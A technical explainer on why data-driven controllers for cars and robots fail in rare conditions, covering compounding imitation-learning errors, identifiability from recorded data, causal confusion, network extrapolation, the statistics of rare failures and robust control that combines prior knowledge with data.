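# Why data-driven controllers fail in rare conditions, and what domain knowledge and adversarial examples add

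## What a data-driven controller is and what counts as a rare condition

A controller is a rule that determines what a machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes, how much power a generator feeds into the grid, or where a walking robot puts its foot. Engineers can write this rule by hand or derive it from the physics of the machine. In a data-driven controller, some or all of the rule is learned from recorded or simulated experience.

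Controllers built this way often work well in conditions that are common in their training data and badly in conditions that are rare in it. In driving, electricity supply and robotics, the rare conditions include many of the dangerous ones. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to an assumption behind most machine learning that the situations met in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Real traffic breaks that assumption, and the models become biased towards common cases. The paper also calls a shift towards methods with built-in knowledge inevitable, but its diagnosis doesn't support so strong a claim. Whether added knowledge helps depends on what exactly goes wrong, and has to be tested.

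### The control loop

Take a car on a motorway that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Many times a second, a radar measures the gap and how fast it is closing. The controller turns those numbers into a braking or throttle command, the command changes the car's speed, and the speed changes the next gap that the radar measures. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write this loop as three equations:

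$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k, r_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ (the gap and the two speeds), $u_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ is any disturbance the controller does not choose, such as the car ahead braking. The controller observes the state only through the measurement $y_k$, which includes sensor noise $v_k$. The reference $r_k$ is the desired gap. The policy $\pi$ maps what the controller observes to the action it takes.

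Control differs from one-off prediction because a controller's actions change what it observes next, which engineers call running in closed loop. Mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next photograph a program receives, but a car that brakes half a second late while closing at 5 metres per second loses 2.5 metres of gap, and its next decision starts from there. Engineers can also test the controller in open loop, by replaying a recorded drive and comparing its commands with the human driver's. The replay always shows the gap the human kept, even if the controller brakes late. An open-loop test can therefore miss the way small errors compound until the car reaches states that no human driver allowed.

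### Three ways to fit a controller

In imitation learning, designers collect pairs of observations and actions from an expert and train a policy to reproduce the actions. Behaviour cloning does this with plain supervised learning. The expert may be a human driver or a slower optimising controller that the policy is meant to approximate. "Historical data" here means a log of what the expert saw and did. The log doesn't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, and a good driver's log contains few near-collisions.

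Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of an expert. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and the algorithm adjusts it to raise the expected sum $\sum_k \gamma^k r(x_k, u_k)$, where $r$ scores each step and $\gamma$, a number below one, discounts later steps. Schoellig and colleagues write that the common versions need very little prior knowledge but a great deal of data, and do not guarantee safety on their own. When the policy is trained in a simulator, real-world data enters only through the measurements used to build that simulator. A simulator helps with rare conditions because it can produce a thousand icy bends on request, but only if someone thought to include ice. A variant called offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed log of past actions and outcomes instead of a simulator. Its known weakness is that the learned policy may prefer actions that the log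 hardly contains.

The remaining approach comes from control theory and designs the controller directly from measured inputs and outputs. It relies on Willems' fundamental lemma, which applies to systems that are linear (their responses scale and add up), do not change over time, and are controllable (inputs can steer them to any state). For such a system, one recorded experiment is enough to describe everything the system can do if the input varied enough, because every other trajectory of a given length is a weighted sum of pieces of the recorded one. Engineers call this condition on the input persistent excitation. A recording of a car under constant throttle would not meet it, even if the recording lasted a year. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) states the condition and builds control laws on the lemma.

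In a toy example, Schoellig and colleagues steered a simulated car to a target using only measured positions, planning 20 steps ahead. On flat ground, the theory requires 51 recorded samples. With far fewer, the planning problem had no solution. With 51, the car behaved exactly as it would under a controller built from the true equations, and more data did not help. On bumpy ground with noisy sensors, the linear assumption no longer held. The controller then needed more data to stabilise the car, and some error remained. The "historical data" here come from a deliberate experiment, and how often a situation occurred in it hardly matters. Ordinary recordings are enough to predict the response to extraordinary inputs while linearity holds, but there is no basis for that extrapolation once it fails.

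### Four things that go by the name of rare

People use "unseen scenario", "corner case", "drift" and "adversarial example" almost interchangeably, but they call for different tests and often for different remedies.

An unseen scenario is a type of situation that does not appear in the training data. It need not be dangerous. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car trained on lane changes and turns but not on joining a motorway.

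A corner case is a rare situation that the controller must still handle, and it can consist entirely of familiar parts. In another of Breitenstein and colleagues' examples, a car in the next lane swerves in front without indicating and forces hard braking. The training data may contain many cars, lane changes and instances of hard braking, but rarely this combination. This is the case to worry about for the distance-keeping car. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) points out that braking hard enough to avoid the car in front may cause a collision from behind.

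Drift can occur without any single situation being unusual. As the brakes wear and the mix of vehicles on the road changes, the training data gradually stop matching real conditions. *Corner cases in machine learning processes* (Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick, 2024) notes that someone has to detect such a change during operation and update the model. Looking for unusual individual inputs may not reveal it.

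An adversarial example is an input, disturbance or scenario that someone searched for because it makes the controller fail. The term describes how the case was found and implies nothing about how often it occurs. Evidence that a controller has learned to withstand tiny malicious changes to its camera image therefore doesn't show that it can drive in snow. Heidecker and colleagues count adversarial inputs among the corner cases of machine learning, but allow that deliberate manipulation may fall outside the classic meaning of "corner case".

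### Lists of corner cases and definitions from the data

The older way to define corner cases is to describe them. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte et al., 2019) defines a corner case as an unpredictable object of a relevant class in a relevant place. Breitenstein and colleagues sorted examples into five levels by how hard they are to detect, and described the scenes so that others could film them.

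Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such lists ignore a model's training data. They point out that one published list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the conditionally automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. They define a corner case from the data alone, as a sample $x$ with label $y$ whose probability under the training distribution is close to zero, $P(x, y) \approx 0$. They call a corner case semantic if its content is new, and covariate if its content is familiar but the sensor image as a whole looks different.

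| Level in the list | Example from Breitenstein and colleagues | Treatment by Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The setting sun blinds the camera | Covariate |
| Domain | Piles of snow line the streets | Covariate |
| Object | A bear stands in a residential street | Semantic |
| Scene | A storm has blown a tree onto the road | Depends on whether the model ties objects to places |
| Scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | Only partly covered, because one image does not hold the needed context |

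Under this definition, a corner case stops being one as soon as the training data include it, which usefully makes the term relative to a particular model and dataset. The definition still depends on human choices. No two camera images are identical, so "close to zero" needs some measure of similarity, which Schmidt and colleagues have to estimate from distances inside a trained network. The last row of the table is a more serious gap for control. A driver slows down beside parked cars because a child might appear, even if nothing in the current image is unusual. Schmidt and colleagues leave such cases, which need context over time, to future work.

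Heidecker and colleagues tie the definition to consequences instead. They found four families of definitions in the literature, built on wrong behaviour, on relevance to the task, on novelty, and on how much a sample would teach the model. Their proposal combines several of these. An input $x$ is a corner case if even the best available prediction $\hat{y}$ leaves a large expected loss, weighted by relevance:

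$$\min_{\hat{y}} \int w(x, y, c)\, \ell(y, \hat{y})\, p(y \mid x)\, dy > \tau$$

The weight $w$ makes a cyclist just ahead count for more than one far off, $c$ is the context of the task, and $\tau$ is a threshold set by the user. The formula accounts for relevance to the task, which rarity alone does not, since a rare cloud formation doesn't matter to a car. The difficulty is that, in operation, the probability of each outcome, $p(y \mid x)$, has to come from the model. If the model is confident and wrong, the calculated expected loss will be small and the formula will miss a case it should catch. Heidecker and colleagues therefore insist on calibration, meaning that stated confidence should match actual accuracy, but they concede that calibration is useless once the data in operation differ from the calibration data.

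Both approaches are useful, because a list of rare conditions helps testers write a test and a definition based on the training distribution helps them decide whether that test is new to a given controller. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a controller "handles corner cases" unless they know what data it was trained on.

### Where knowledge can enter

A second example from Schoellig and colleagues shows why one would expect domain knowledge to help. They fitted models to height measurements along a wavy track, with one stretch left unmeasured. A model that included the track's correct period predicted the missing stretch accurately. A more flexible model without that knowledge gave wide error bands there, which correctly reflected its uncertainty. A model with the wrong structure could give wrong predictions with narrow error bands. Where data are missing, a model's predictions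 depend on its assumptions, even if nobody chose them carefully.

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, surveyed how researchers put such knowledge in. They sorted the work by the source of the knowledge (science, everyday facts, expert experience), by its form (eight kinds, among them algebraic equations, logic rules and simulation results) and by the place where it enters. They distinguish four places: the training data, the set of models under consideration, the learning algorithm and the finished model. For controllers, these become the training data and scenarios, the model structure, the training objective, and the checks made during operation. Wörmann and colleagues supply driving examples of each.

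An early steering network learned from images taken by a forward-facing camera and two extra cameras mounted to the sides. The side images show the road as it would look from a car that has strayed from its lane, and the designers paired each with the steering angle that would bring the car back. They used simple geometry to add states that recordings of competent driving leave out. A later system randomly shifted recorded trajectories for the same purpose, but when the shifts were too strong, the model learned bad driving from them.

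Some networks that predict a vehicle's path end in a layer that encodes how vehicles can move, so they can output only paths that a vehicle could physically follow, even in unfamiliar conditions.

**Training objective.** Designers can add a penalty for breaking a known rule. von Rueden and colleagues write the general form as

$$\lambda_l \sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k L_k(f(x_i), x_i)$$

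where $L$ measures the error against the recorded answers, $R$ discourages needless complexity, and $L_k$ measures how far the model $f$ violates the knowledge. The three $\lambda$ terms set the balance. An "off-road loss", for instance, is the average distance from each predicted point of a path to the nearest drivable point. $L_k$ needs no recorded answer $y_i$, so designers can apply it to situations that no expert ever drove through. But a penalty only discourages, and Wörmann and colleagues mention a further trap: if the network never happens to break a complicated rule during training, the penalty stays at zero and teaches it nothing.

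Some methods check for problems while the controller is operating. One collision-avoidance system uses a second network to reconstruct each camera image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unfamiliar, so the system switches to a cautious mode. Another method computes every feasible next move of the surrounding road users and keeps a manoeuvre ready that avoids them all. Safety filters change an action when a model predicts that it would lead to an unsafe state.

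von Rueden and colleagues found most published work in the two middle places, structure and objective. Where researchers did check finished models against knowledge, they mainly wanted conformity with known constraints, whereas those who put knowledge into the training data mostly wanted to manage with less data. None of it comes free. According to Wörmann and colleagues, built-in knowledge costs human labour and narrows the range of solutions that learning can find, and traffic sometimes requires a driver to break a rule in order to protect a life.

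### What different kinds of evidence can show

Willems' lemma is a theorem, so it covers every case that meets its premises, including cases that nobody has recorded. It does not establish whether a real car on a real road meets those premises.

In a simulator, an experimenter can easily test a remedy by running the same sudden lane change a thousand times with it and a thousand times without. But the simulator contains only the dangers its builders put in, and its other drivers may be more predictable than real ones. Competitions also use simulators, but an outside body sets the scenarios and the score, so entrants cannot pick the cases that suit their method. They can still tune their entries to the score, and a winning entry often combines so many ingredients that it is hard to tell which ones improved its performance.

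Trials on physical machines include the effects of friction, delay and worn parts, which simulators tend to understate. These trials are expensive, so few are run, and experimenters have good reasons not to stage the worst cases. Records from deployed systems are the only direct evidence of how often rare conditions occur and what happens when they do. But operators choose where and when their vehicles run, conditions do not occur at random, and the most serious failures may be so rare that even a very long record contains only a handful.

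## Theory of why past data do not settle behaviour in rare states

A controller's small errors can carry it into states its training log hardly covers. The amount of harm depends on the kind of actions, the physics of the machine, and what its designers know beyond the data.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a policy copies an expert and, in states the expert visited, picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. After its first wrong action it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the calculation. In a run of $H$ steps, the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and that mistake spoils the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected number of spoiled steps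 is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \le H^2\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a run of 100 steps loses about 4.9 steps on average and a run of 200 loses about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each prediction had no effect on the next step, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps. An open-loop test on held-out recordings would show 99.9% agreement with the expert in all these cases.

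Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the bound on extra cost grows with the square of the run length, or horizon, $H$. This is a worst case, since some errors can be corrected, as when a car drifts ten centimetres towards the lane marking and someone steers it back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave a bound that accounts for such recovery. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and let $\epsilon$ be the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits. The extra cost is at most $uH\epsilon$. On an ordinary road $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, but on a cliff edge one wrong action can add as much cost as the whole rest of the run.

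### Going back to the expert

A low error rate is hard to achieve in the policy's own states because the recordings come from the expert's. DAgger (dataset aggregation), proposed by Ross and colleagues, collects the missing states by running the policy. It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learned policy then runs by itself, and the expert labels every state it reached with the action they would have taken. Those labelled states join the dataset, a new policy learns from all of it, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds, the expert can take over some of the steps so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

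Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A linear controller set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. With plain cloning, more laps from the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were very similar and hardly ever showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings had no example of getting unstuck.

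However, somebody has to supply the labels. For a car, this means letting a partly trained policy drive, or asking a human to name the right steering angle in a situation they are not controlling. Questioning the expert also doesn't always help. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case the loss after $N$ runs is at least proportional to $|S|H^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible states, even if the learner can question the expert during all $N$ runs. The learner finds out nothing about states that no run reached, and the proof uses a system in which entering one of them adds to the loss for the rest of the run. Plain cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic.

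Knowledge of the physics did improve the rate. If the learner knows exactly how each action changes the state, the loss falls to the order of $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, or of $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$ where that is smaller. DAgger's better guarantee still holds because it assumes that the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, which is not true in the worst case.

### When the horizon penalty disappears

Quadratic growth turns out to depend partly on how one trains the copy and how one counts its errors. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges the policy $\log(1/\pi(a \mid x))$ for each recorded action $a$ in state $x$. Practitioners use this loss widely anyway. For a deterministic expert $\pi^\star$ and a learned policy $\hat\pi$, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

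$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the range of that total, $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The horizon does not appear because the proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The copy and the expert are in identical states until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement during a run is the same whichever is in control. A bound on that chance for the expert's runs therefore also holds for the copy's runs.

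This result holds only if the total reward has a fixed range and one set of parameters governs all steps. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows linearly. If each step has separate parameters, the quadratic growth returns. For an expert who acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can also grow quadratically when every step earns a reward. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not make the copy worse.

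They also assume that the set of candidate policies contains the expert's, which is doubtful for driving. A human driver can hear a siren or make eye contact with a cyclist, and a policy that receives only a camera image cannot match every decision that depends on such cues.

### Two machines that fit the same data

Copying the expert's actions is one problem. Another is that the recordings, however many there are, may not be enough to determine how the machine would respond to a different controller.

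Let $x$ be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, $u$ a steering correction, and $x' = ax + bu$ the distance one step later. Without steering, the distance is multiplied by $a$ at each step, and $b$ is the strength of the steering. The expert always steers by $u = -0.7x$, and the recordings show the distance halving at every step. Two cars with very different values of $a$ and $b$ can fit these recordings exactly.

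| | Car with mild steering | Car with sharp steering |
|---|---|---|
| $(a, b)$ | $(1.2,\ 1)$ | $(2.6,\ 3)$ |
| Recorded controller, $u = -0.7x$ | $x' = 0.5x$ | $x' = 0.5x$ |
| New controller, $u = -1.3x$ | $x' = -0.1x$ | $x' = -1.3x$ |

An engineer who believes the car has mild steering has good reason to switch to the new controller, because it would cut the deviation to a tenth at each step. If the steering is actually sharp, each correction sends the car to the other side, 30% further out than before. A deviation of 10 centimetres becomes 13, then 17, and after ten steps it is about 1.4 metres.

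A million more recordings under the old controller would not help, since every pair with $a - 0.7b = 0.5$ fits them equally well. Knowing $b$ would determine $a$. For example, if $b = 1$, then $a = 1.2$. For any pair that fits the recordings, the new controller gives $x' = (0.5 - 0.6b)x$, which is stable for every positive $b$ below 2.5. So an engineer needs only an upper limit on the strength of the steering to decide whether this change is safe.

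These recordings lack persistent excitation, the condition on the input that Willems' lemma requires. *Data-conforming data-driven control* (Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu, 2024) gives a version of this condition in which the matrix whose rows hold the recorded states and actions must have full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Here the row of actions is $-0.7$ times the row of states, so the matrix has rank one instead of two. If the expert adds a small random nudge $v$ to each correction, the data follow $x' = 0.5x + bv$, and the response to the nudge reveals $b$.

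Data that pass this test determine the system's behaviour only if the system is linear. Ramadan and colleagues warn that a nonlinear machine's data can look linear when the old controller kept it in a small region. A new controller designed from the linear model may push the machine into states the data never covered, where the model's predictions are wrong. Their design method therefore penalizes a controller more heavily the further its expected spread of states and actions is from the spread in the data. Engineers can then change the controller a little, collect new data, refit the model and repeat. How large each change should be is a judgement, because a heavy penalty also limits improvement.

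Tuning a controller directly on measured performance, without a model, can also fail, as Sznaier and Bozdag (2025) show in *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems*. They took a one-variable system that is unstable by itself, equivalent to $x' = 1.1x + u$, and searched for the controller that best followed a brief pulse in the reference signal. The search found one with about 9% less tracking error than the best controller that keeps the whole loop stable. It achieved this by cancelling the unstable part of the system exactly, so the instability never appeared in the measured error. An arbitrarily small disturbance to the action then made the output grow without limit. A small neural network tuned in the same way also failed.

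Adding noise during training solved the problem only when the noise was added in the right place. Sznaier and Bozdag found that adding noise to the action produced a safe controller but reduced performance by 25%, while adding it to the reference signal changed nothing. For another system, adding noise to the action was the wrong choice. Choosing where to add noise therefore requires knowledge of the system, even for a method that is said to need no model.

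### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The result of Foster and colleagues relies on the learned policy matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time. That is plausible when the choice is between a few buttons, but a steering angle is a real number, and a learned policy will almost always get it slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner estimates a function of one variable from $n$ noiseless samples. The typical error can shrink like $1/n$ while the chance of an exact match, in the worst case, stays at zero. How well the policy performs then depends on whether the machine damps small errors or amplifies them.

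Their assumptions look favourable. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so its action changes gradually with the state. The system is smooth as well, and stable in a very strong sense. Take any two starting states and any two sequences of actions, and the resulting runs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1} - \tilde{x}_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1 - \tilde{x}_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k - \tilde{u}_k\|, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

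so the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. This holds when the machine runs without feedback and also when the expert controls it. The learner receives $n$ recorded runs of $H$ steps, does not know the dynamics and cannot experiment.

Simchowitz and colleagues call a policy simple if it reacts only to the current state, if its average action varies smoothly with that state, and if any randomness it adds is the same in every state. A smooth network with fixed Gaussian noise qualifies. They construct a family of problems in which a learner can bring the error on the expert's states down to the order of $\epsilon_n$, a quantity that shrinks as a power of $n$. Yet for every method that returns a simple policy, some problem in the family leads to an error in operation of at least

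$$C_2 \min\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ 1/(ML^2)\}$$

where $C_2$ is a constant and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply the policy's average action can change and how sharply it can bend. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and more than 17,000 for 200. The theorem restricts the finished policy and leaves the training method open, so offline reinforcement learning does not get round it either.

The proof resembles the example of the two cars. It uses two systems, each with two directions of movement. The expert's recordings near the resting point vary along only one direction, and there both systems and both experts behave identically. In the other direction the learner has to pick a feedback gain $k$ without data. If it copies the expert where it does have data, each step multiplies an error in the unobserved direction by

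$$|1 + \mu + k| \ \text{ in one system, and } \ |k - (1 - \tfrac{\mu}{4})| \ \text{ in the other}$$

where $\mu$ is a small positive constant of the construction. With $\mu = 0.2$, stability requires a $k$ between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$ in one system and between $-0.05$ and $1.95$ in the other, and no number lies in both ranges. The best compromise, $k = -0.125$, still multiplies the error by 1.075 at every step, which is more than a thousandfold over 100 steps. The initial error comes from a curved piece of the expert's policy in another region, which no finite set of samples determines exactly.

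Both systems are stable by themselves, so doing nothing would be safe. Copying the expert is dangerous because the copied action cancels a coupling between the two directions that had kept one of the systems stable. In simulations on such a system, the error on held-out expert data fell throughout training, while the cloned policy performed worse and worse when run. Random actions ended up performing better than any of the learned policies that chose one action at a time.

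This result proves that such a family exists. It does not establish that an ordinary car or robot arm belongs to one, but it shows that smoothness, stability and a low error on recordings do not together rule that out. The result is harsher for machines that may be unstable by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, if the state has enough dimensions, every method that learns only from the expert's runs can suffer an error of order $2^H\epsilon_n$, up to a cap, whatever kind of policy it returns.

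### Ways out of the exponential bound

Each known way around this result removes one of its premises. The premise most relevant to domain knowledge is that the dynamics are unknown. Designers who know the dynamics can consider only policies that keep their particular machine stable, although searching through those policies may take a great deal of computation. In the construction above, a designer who knows which of the two systems is present can choose from a wide range of safe gains.

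Better data can also help. If the states the expert visits spread out in every direction with a smooth density, plain behaviour cloning works, and its error bound grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. This holds even if the machine is unstable by itself, as long as the expert stabilises it.

Richer policies can also help, as a one-variable example shows. Let $x_{t+1} = \pm\rho x_t + u_t$, where the learner knows $\rho > 1$ but not the sign. A smooth, fixed rule fails for one of the two signs. A rule that alternates between $u = -\rho x$ and $u = +\rho x$ reaches zero within two steps for either sign, though it may overshoot once. A policy with memory can infer the sign from a single step and cancel the $\pm\rho x$ term from then on. Simchowitz and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence for why robotics has moved to more complicated policies, even for imitating an expert who does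 the task in only one way.

One such complication is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and the machine carries them out before the policy receives a new measurement. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that chunking can remove the exponential growth in error if the machine is stable by itself, although control engineers usually advise against ignoring measurements. While a chunk runs, the policy's errors cannot feed back on themselves, and the machine's own stability damps the deviation. If the chunks are long enough and each is consistent with some stable model of the machine, the error over a run stays within a constant factor of the error on the recordings, however long the run is. A policy that predicts a chunk but replans after every action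 does not get this protection.

Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated robot arm that hangs up a tool, and slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not stable by itself. Whether to use chunking therefore depends on whether the machine is stable by itself. Robot arms often are, because a low-level controller already tracks the positions that the policy commands.

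Machines that do not qualify need different training data. Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine off course, so the dataset includes the expert's corrections. With a mixture of clean and noisy runs, their error bound grows linearly with the horizon. Full persistent excitation is unnecessary because the policy's errors enter the machine through the same actuators as the noise, so the noise explores most thoroughly the directions in which errors would grow fastest. On HalfCheetah, a single round of noisy data worked about as well as DAgger, without running a half-trained policy to collect it. Training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones failed badly at high noise levels.

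The guarantee holds only if the dynamics are smooth and the expert recovers from the nudges. It also requires nudging the vehicle during driving, which is hard to imagine anyone allowing on a busy motorway. Waymo's researchers instead perturbed recorded trajectories when they trained their driving network, ChauffeurNet. A more basic limit is that noise and DAgger both add data near the runs that someone actually made. If none of those runs included ice or a child behind a parked van, the new data won't include them either.

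### Right actions for the wrong reasons

A policy can also reproduce the expert's actions from a cue that did not influence the expert's decision. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that receives images of the road and the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so the network never starts braking. A network that cannot see the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

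The light and the braking go together in every recording, including the held-out ones that engineers use for testing, so more data of the same kind does not help. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Atari games and simulated control tasks by showing the policy its own previous action, which usually predicts the next one very well. Their remedy is to train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then use a few trial runs or questions to the expert to find the subset that leads to good behaviour. As with DAgger, the information that resolves the confusion comes from closed-loop experience or from a person.

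In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer throughout the training distribution but has no dependable connection to the task. A network that has seen pedestrians step out only at marked crossings may learn to slow down for the stripes instead of the pedestrians. In common conditions the two appear together, so an engineer cannot tell from the results which the network is using. In rare conditions one appears without the other, as simulator tests of driving networks have shown.

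As in the example of the two cars, several explanations fit the data equally well, and their differences matter only when a new controller or a new condition breaks the old pattern. Causal knowledge, such as the fact that braking turns on the brake light, can rule out an explanation that no amount of passively recorded data would rule out.

### What a network does beyond its data

A neural network produces an output for any input, even one far outside its training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied these outputs for networks with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that, for very wide networks trained by gradient descent, the output approaches a straight line along every direction leading away from the training data. Such a network can therefore extrapolate a linear relation if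 its training data cover all the directions, but it gets most curved relations wrong.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop, which is 56 metres at 30 metres per second. Suppose a network has learned this relation perfectly up to that speed and extrapolates in a straight line from there. At 50 metres per second it predicts 131 metres, but the true distance is 156. Underestimating the distance is dangerous, and the error would not have shown up in the training data.

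Xu and colleagues advise building the known nonlinearity into the input or the architecture, so that the network only has to learn a linear function. If the designer supplies $v^2$ instead of $v$, the same kind of network can extrapolate correctly. Domain knowledge then replaces the missing data, but only where the formula holds. On ice the deceleration changes, and a network that uses the right formula with the dry-road deceleration will be wrong at every speed.

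### The arithmetic of rare failures

Perhaps the simplest reply to all these theorems is to test the finished controller and see whether it fails. Suppose it passes $n$ independent trials. If it fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

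By the statistical rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. These bounds hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use, and the controller stays the same throughout. A thousand laps of one sunny test track are not independent samples of driving, and strictly speaking, the count restarts after a software update.

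*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because the precision depends on the number of deaths observed, and about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ are needed. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Human drivers caused 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

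The overall figure can also hide a high rate of fatal crashes in one condition. If one mile in ten thousand is icy, a fleet that has completed its 275 million miles has driven only 27,500 of them on ice. If none of those icy miles involved a fatal crash, that shows only that such crashes happen less than about once per 9,200 icy miles, a bound ten thousand times looser than the one for driving as a whole.

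Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the scarcity of safety-critical events hampers training as well as testing. If these events make up a fraction $p$ of the samples, only about $np$ of $n$ samples carry any information about them, and an estimate of their frequency has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$. For events that occur once in a million samples, reducing this error to 10% takes 100 million samples. Learning algorithms adjust a policy using averages over small batches of data. Most batches contain no critical event, and the occasional batch with one gives a large, noisy correction. Critical events also differ in road layout, weather and the movements of everyone involved, so a hundred of them may include only one of any particular kind.

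These numbers apply to data in which events appear at their natural frequency. Designers can improve on them by sampling critical events far more often than they occur and weighting the results to compensate. To do this, they need some idea of which events are critical and how likely each one is, and ordinary logs are a poor source of both.

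## Theory of what domain knowledge can guarantee

Designers who know enough about a machine can sometimes prove that it will stay safe even in states that are absent from the recorded data. Such a proof depends on assumptions, for example that a car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared. A rare condition can break these assumptions, just as it can fall outside the data a policy was trained on.

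### Controllers that work for every system that fits

In the example of the two cars, an upper limit on the strength of the steering settled a question that the recordings left open. Berberich, Scherer and Allgöwer (2020), in *Combining Prior Knowledge and Data for Robust Controller Design*, turned this kind of reasoning into a design method for linear systems. Prior knowledge, such as a known equation or a bound on a parameter, defines a set $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ of systems that could be the real one. The recorded data and a bound on the noise define a second set, $\Delta_{\text{learnt}}$, of systems that could have produced the recording. If both kinds of information are correct, the real system lies in the intersection:

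$$\Delta_{\text{com}} = \Delta_{\text{prior}} \cap \Delta_{\text{learnt}}$$

The method then searches for a single controller that is stable, with a guaranteed level of performance, for every system in $\Delta_{\text{com}}$.

A smaller set of possible systems permits less cautious control, because removing systems from the set cannot make the worst case worse. For example, let a car's distance from the centre of its lane change as $x' = ax + u + w$, where $u$ is the steering correction and $w$ is a gust that moves the car by at most 10 centimetres per step. Suppose engineers know from the car's design that $a$ lies between 1.2 and 2.0. In one recorded step without steering, the car went from 25 to 30 centimetres off centre, so $a = (0.30 - w)/0.25$ lies between 0.8 and 1.6. The controller $u = -Kx$ multiplies the distance by $a - K$ at each step, and the best choice of $K$ is the middle of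 the range of $a$. With either the design knowledge or the recorded step alone, the range is 0.8 wide, the factor can be as large as 0.4, and the engineers can guarantee only that the car stays within $0.1/(1-0.4)$ metres of the centre, or 16.7 centimetres. With both, $a$ lies between 1.2 and 1.6, the factor is at most 0.2, and they can guarantee 12.5 centimetres.

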